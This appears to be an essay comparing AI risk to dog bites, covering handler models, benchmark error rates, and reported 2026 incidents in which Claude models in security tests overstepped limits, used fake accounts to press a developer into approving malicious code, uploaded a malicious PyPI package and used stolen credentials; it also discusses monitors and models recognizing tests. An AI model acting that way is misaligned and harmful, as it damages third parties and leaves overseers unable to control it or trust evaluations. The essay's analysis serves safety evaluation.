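Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, uses dogs as a model for how people should work with AI systems whose reasoning they can't inspect, especially in medicine and war. The handler of a military dog can't explain why the dog acts as it does, but learns from long experience with it when it is likely to misbehave. Wood thinks people who deploy these systems should see themselves as handlers, not users. They would help train the system, try to trick or break it, decide when it is safe to let it act, and help repair it when it goes wrong. They would also answer for its actions, as a dog's handler does, so there would be less doubt about who was responsible.

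Some of the dog evidence supports this. Detection dogs found fewer targets when they worked with an unfamiliar handler, so a test of the dog alone would have overestimated how well it would do with someone new. But familiarity mostly reveals frequent problems. Drogo had worked with his handler for a year without known trouble before he bit a passerby. Wood points out that owners often trust a pet more than an animal psychologist would, and concedes that they aren't always better at predicting its behavior, so familiarity can make people more confident without making them more accurate. The experiments with detection dogs suggest that handlers can also cause errors.

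Wood lists several ways in which AI systems differ from dogs. Military AI systems may share a network, so one failure can spread to many machines. Dogs make mistakes out of fear or frenzy, while AI systems make them because of programming errors, bad training data or an enemy's interference. A dog's mistake is usually specific to one occasion, but an AI system's mistake may reflect a fault that affects everything it does. Wood also worries that handlers will become too attached, and cites a soldier who ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to retrieve a robot.

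Frequent updates are a further problem for the proposal. A handler can work with the same dog for years, but developers often replace a model within months, and what a handler learned about the old one may not apply to the new one. Wood suggests keeping the same AI program and moving it between replaceable machines. That would keep a handler's knowledge useful only until someone retrained the program.

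### How often AI systems make simple mistakes

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture aren't steaming. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% (range 80.5% to 92.4%) when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and close variants of a question.

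Repetition alone would produce much of that drop. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets four answers in a row right only 89% of the time.

These questions are also harder for AI models than a random set of easy questions would be, because Kelly and colleagues built the test from questions that at least one of five models had got wrong at least once in four tries. Errors in reading images accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, so models that work only with text may be more reliable than the averages suggest.

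Small changes in wording affect the results too. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) compares models' answers to original and reworded questions from six standard tests. On a set of school math problems, the median model answered 94% of the original questions correctly, but only 78% correctly under every wording. On a test of using software tools, the figures were 74% and 58%. Some of the errors weren't due to a lack of ability, because the median model could answer 64% of the math problems it had got wrong if they were worded differently.

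When an AI system miscounts mugs, the error is more like a guide dog's failure to stop at a curb than a dog bite. The miscount doesn't hurt anyone by itself, and how much it matters depends on what someone is relying on the system to do.

### Counting harmful actions

For an AI system, the closest equivalent of a dog bite is a harmful action that nobody authorized. Some of the best counts come from security tests of Anthropic's Claude models. In the summer of 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported on a test in which Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve hidden data from a simulated computer network. The testers had deliberately given it internet access and turned off the usual safeguards against hacking. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the test in nine of 43 runs and affected real people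 and organizations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes how it used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code.

In a separate assessment, Anthropic describes four incidents in which its models broke into real systems during similar exercises. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used login details from one of them to get into a security company's database.

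The rate of such actions depends on the denominator even more than the rate of dog bites does:

| What counts as a trial | Runs with harmful actions | Total | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's runs with Mythos 5 | 9 | 43 | 1 in 5 |
| Anthropic's security tests that might have had internet access | 6 | About 141,000 | 1 in 23,500 |
| All the transcripts in Anthropic's wider search | 7 | About 481 million | 1 in 69 million |

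The first rate is for one model under conditions that made harm easy, and with only 43 runs the true figure could be between about 11% and 35%. The last rate is low partly because the search covered many transcripts in which the model was doing something harmless or had no internet access. A more useful denominator would be the number of runs in which a model had internet access and couldn't complete its task without exceeding its limits.

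These figures don't measure how often such behavior occurs in ordinary use. The models were supposed to be hacking something, and they ran without safeguards that customers' versions have. Anthropic thinks such behavior is unlikely when nobody has asked for a cyberattack. That is plausible, but a lack of complaints is only weak evidence for it if ordinary users have no reason to look for the behavior.

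Outside reviewers have judged the overall danger from Anthropic's models to be low so far. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, a group that evaluates AI models, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the models it had in July 2026 was probably low. They attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities rather than to reliably good behavior. Their review was relatively brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on much more internal data, also judged catastrophic risk to be low. But METR thought the models might already have crossed an early warning threshold for automating AI research. Anthropic had raised its rating for the risk from misaligned models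 from "very low" to "low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

### Which differences favor AI systems

A dog's size and strength limit the harm it can do. The Chihuahuas in the Orange County data seldom caused serious wounds, which reflects their small jaws more than their temperament. If AI models are safe mainly because their abilities are limited, their record offers the same limited reassurance, and it will become less relevant as they become more capable. Most AI errors are much less harmful than a bite, but the worst could be far more harmful than any dog attack, which is a strong reason not to rely on the dog comparison.

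AI failures are also less independent than dog bites because copies of a model are identical. One of Anthropic's four incidents consisted of four runs of the same exercise with another model, Claude Opus 4.7. In every run, the model attacked the same real company, which shared a name with the fictional target. Counting these as four separate failures would be misleading because the same mistaken assumption appeared in all of them. Identical copies also have an advantage, since engineers who find a fault in one can correct it in all of them, while curing one dog's fear of children doesn't help other dogs.

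The runs in Anthropic's four incidents each lasted between 10 and 34 hours, which was plenty of time to intervene if somebody had been watching. People can't read everything that millions of AI systems do, so they need automatic monitors, which can work as fast as the systems do. Anthropic found that its new monitors for blocking actions in real time reliably caught this kind of behavior. Another monitor, which checks a model's written reasoning afterwards, would have missed the PyPI incident because the reasoning led it to classify the events as not real. Parents who are in the room but misread the dog give a child the same kind of incomplete protection.

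AI systems also change quickly. A new version can correct a problem within months, but it can also make the previous version's safety record out of date. Dogs change much more slowly, although the XL Bully shows that breeders can make a population more dangerous within a few decades.

People are more likely to notice a dog bite than an AI system's intrusion. Anthropic reached two of the three organizations affected by the first incidents it found, and neither had detected anything. Anthropic itself began looking only after OpenAI, a rival developer, disclosed that its own models had accessed another company's systems during testing, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). The earliest incident took place in January 2026, but Anthropic didn't identify it until August. But an AI system can leave a complete record of what it did, which almost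 no dog bite does. Anthropic could search 481 million transcripts, while nobody can go back and count unreported bites. How easily people can find AI failures therefore depends on whether someone keeps the records and searches them.

AI developers can also respond quickly once someone finds a problem. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations the day it found signs of trouble. But a quick response helps only if the damage can still be repaired. A society can change its laws after thousands of dog bites, but it may not get the chance to learn from an AI failure that kills everyone.

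AI systems have a clear advantage over dogs in testing, because researchers can rerun a model from the moment before a failure, which is impossible with a dog that has bitten someone. Anthropic restarted the Mythos 5 run from particular points and changed the evidence in front of the model to see how it would respond. Making it clearer that the internet was real had little effect, and the model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In another incident, a research model had broken off its attack on realizing that the target was real. When researchers reran that point, it continued the attack most of the time, so the original stop was weak evidence of good judgment.

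Developers can also test whether retraining helped. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Even 30% is alarming, but the researchers designed the simulation to bring out the behavior. Like the finding that family dogs often snap when young children pull their tails, this result reveals a weakness but doesn't show how often it will cause harm under normal conditions.

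These tests still depend on someone thinking of the right situation. Anthropic's pre-release checks did not reveal behavior this serious. The company had never tried an exercise with no permitted solution that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality.

### When a system recognizes a test

Some dogs that are aggressive at home stay calm in a shelter's behavior test, but there is little reason to think they understand the test's purpose. An AI model may be able to detect that it is being tested and behave differently as a result. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of real situations, but recognizes 95% of tests and always behaves well in those. Testers would then see misbehavior in only 0.05% of trials, one-twentieth of the true rate. Running more of the same tests would make this estimate more precise but would not correct it.

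One limitation listed in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes. Anthropic and AISI agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested, but XenoSpectrum reports that they disagree about whether its successors behaved better because of improved training or because they recognized the test.

Tests can also make models look more dangerous than they are. The newer models in Anthropic's simulation took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated. They might have held back if the targets had been real, in which case the 30% overstates the danger. Yet Mythos 5 also described its surroundings as simulated while it was attacking real systems. A model that behaves badly in what it takes to be a simulation is dangerous if it often mistakes real systems for simulated ones. When models can recognize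 tests, good results are therefore less reassuring and bad results are harder to interpret, a problem that researchers studying dogs hardly face.

### A dog's bite rate across a billion users

One bite per 14 dog-years is about 0.07 bites per dog per year, a rate that hundreds of millions of households accept in a pet. If a billion people each used an AI system that committed harmful acts at that rate, there would be about 70 million harmful acts a year, or more than two every second.

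The calculation illustrates scale, but it can't predict how many harmful acts AI systems will commit, because dogs' behavior doesn't determine a language model's failure rate. The units don't match either, because a dog-year includes thousands of hours around people, while a person might use an AI system for a few minutes a week or have it working all day.

Measuring bites per hour of contact gives a very different total. If a dog spends ten hours a day around people, it bites about once in 51,000 hours. A billion people who each used AI for ten minutes a day would use it for about 61 billion hours a year. At the dogs' hourly rate, AI systems would commit 1.2 million harmful acts a year instead of 70 million. Neither total is more correct, since no one has shown that an hour with a dog and an hour with an AI system carry similar risks.

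The total also leaves out how bad each act is. Seventy million break-ins like the one at the security company would be far worse than seventy million rude replies. Most dog bites are mild because of how dogs bite and how strong they are, so the severity of an AI system's harmful acts may be distributed differently. To make a real forecast, researchers would have to count harmful acts by the AI systems themselves, grade each one by severity, and divide by the number of tasks in which the system could have done that kind of harm.
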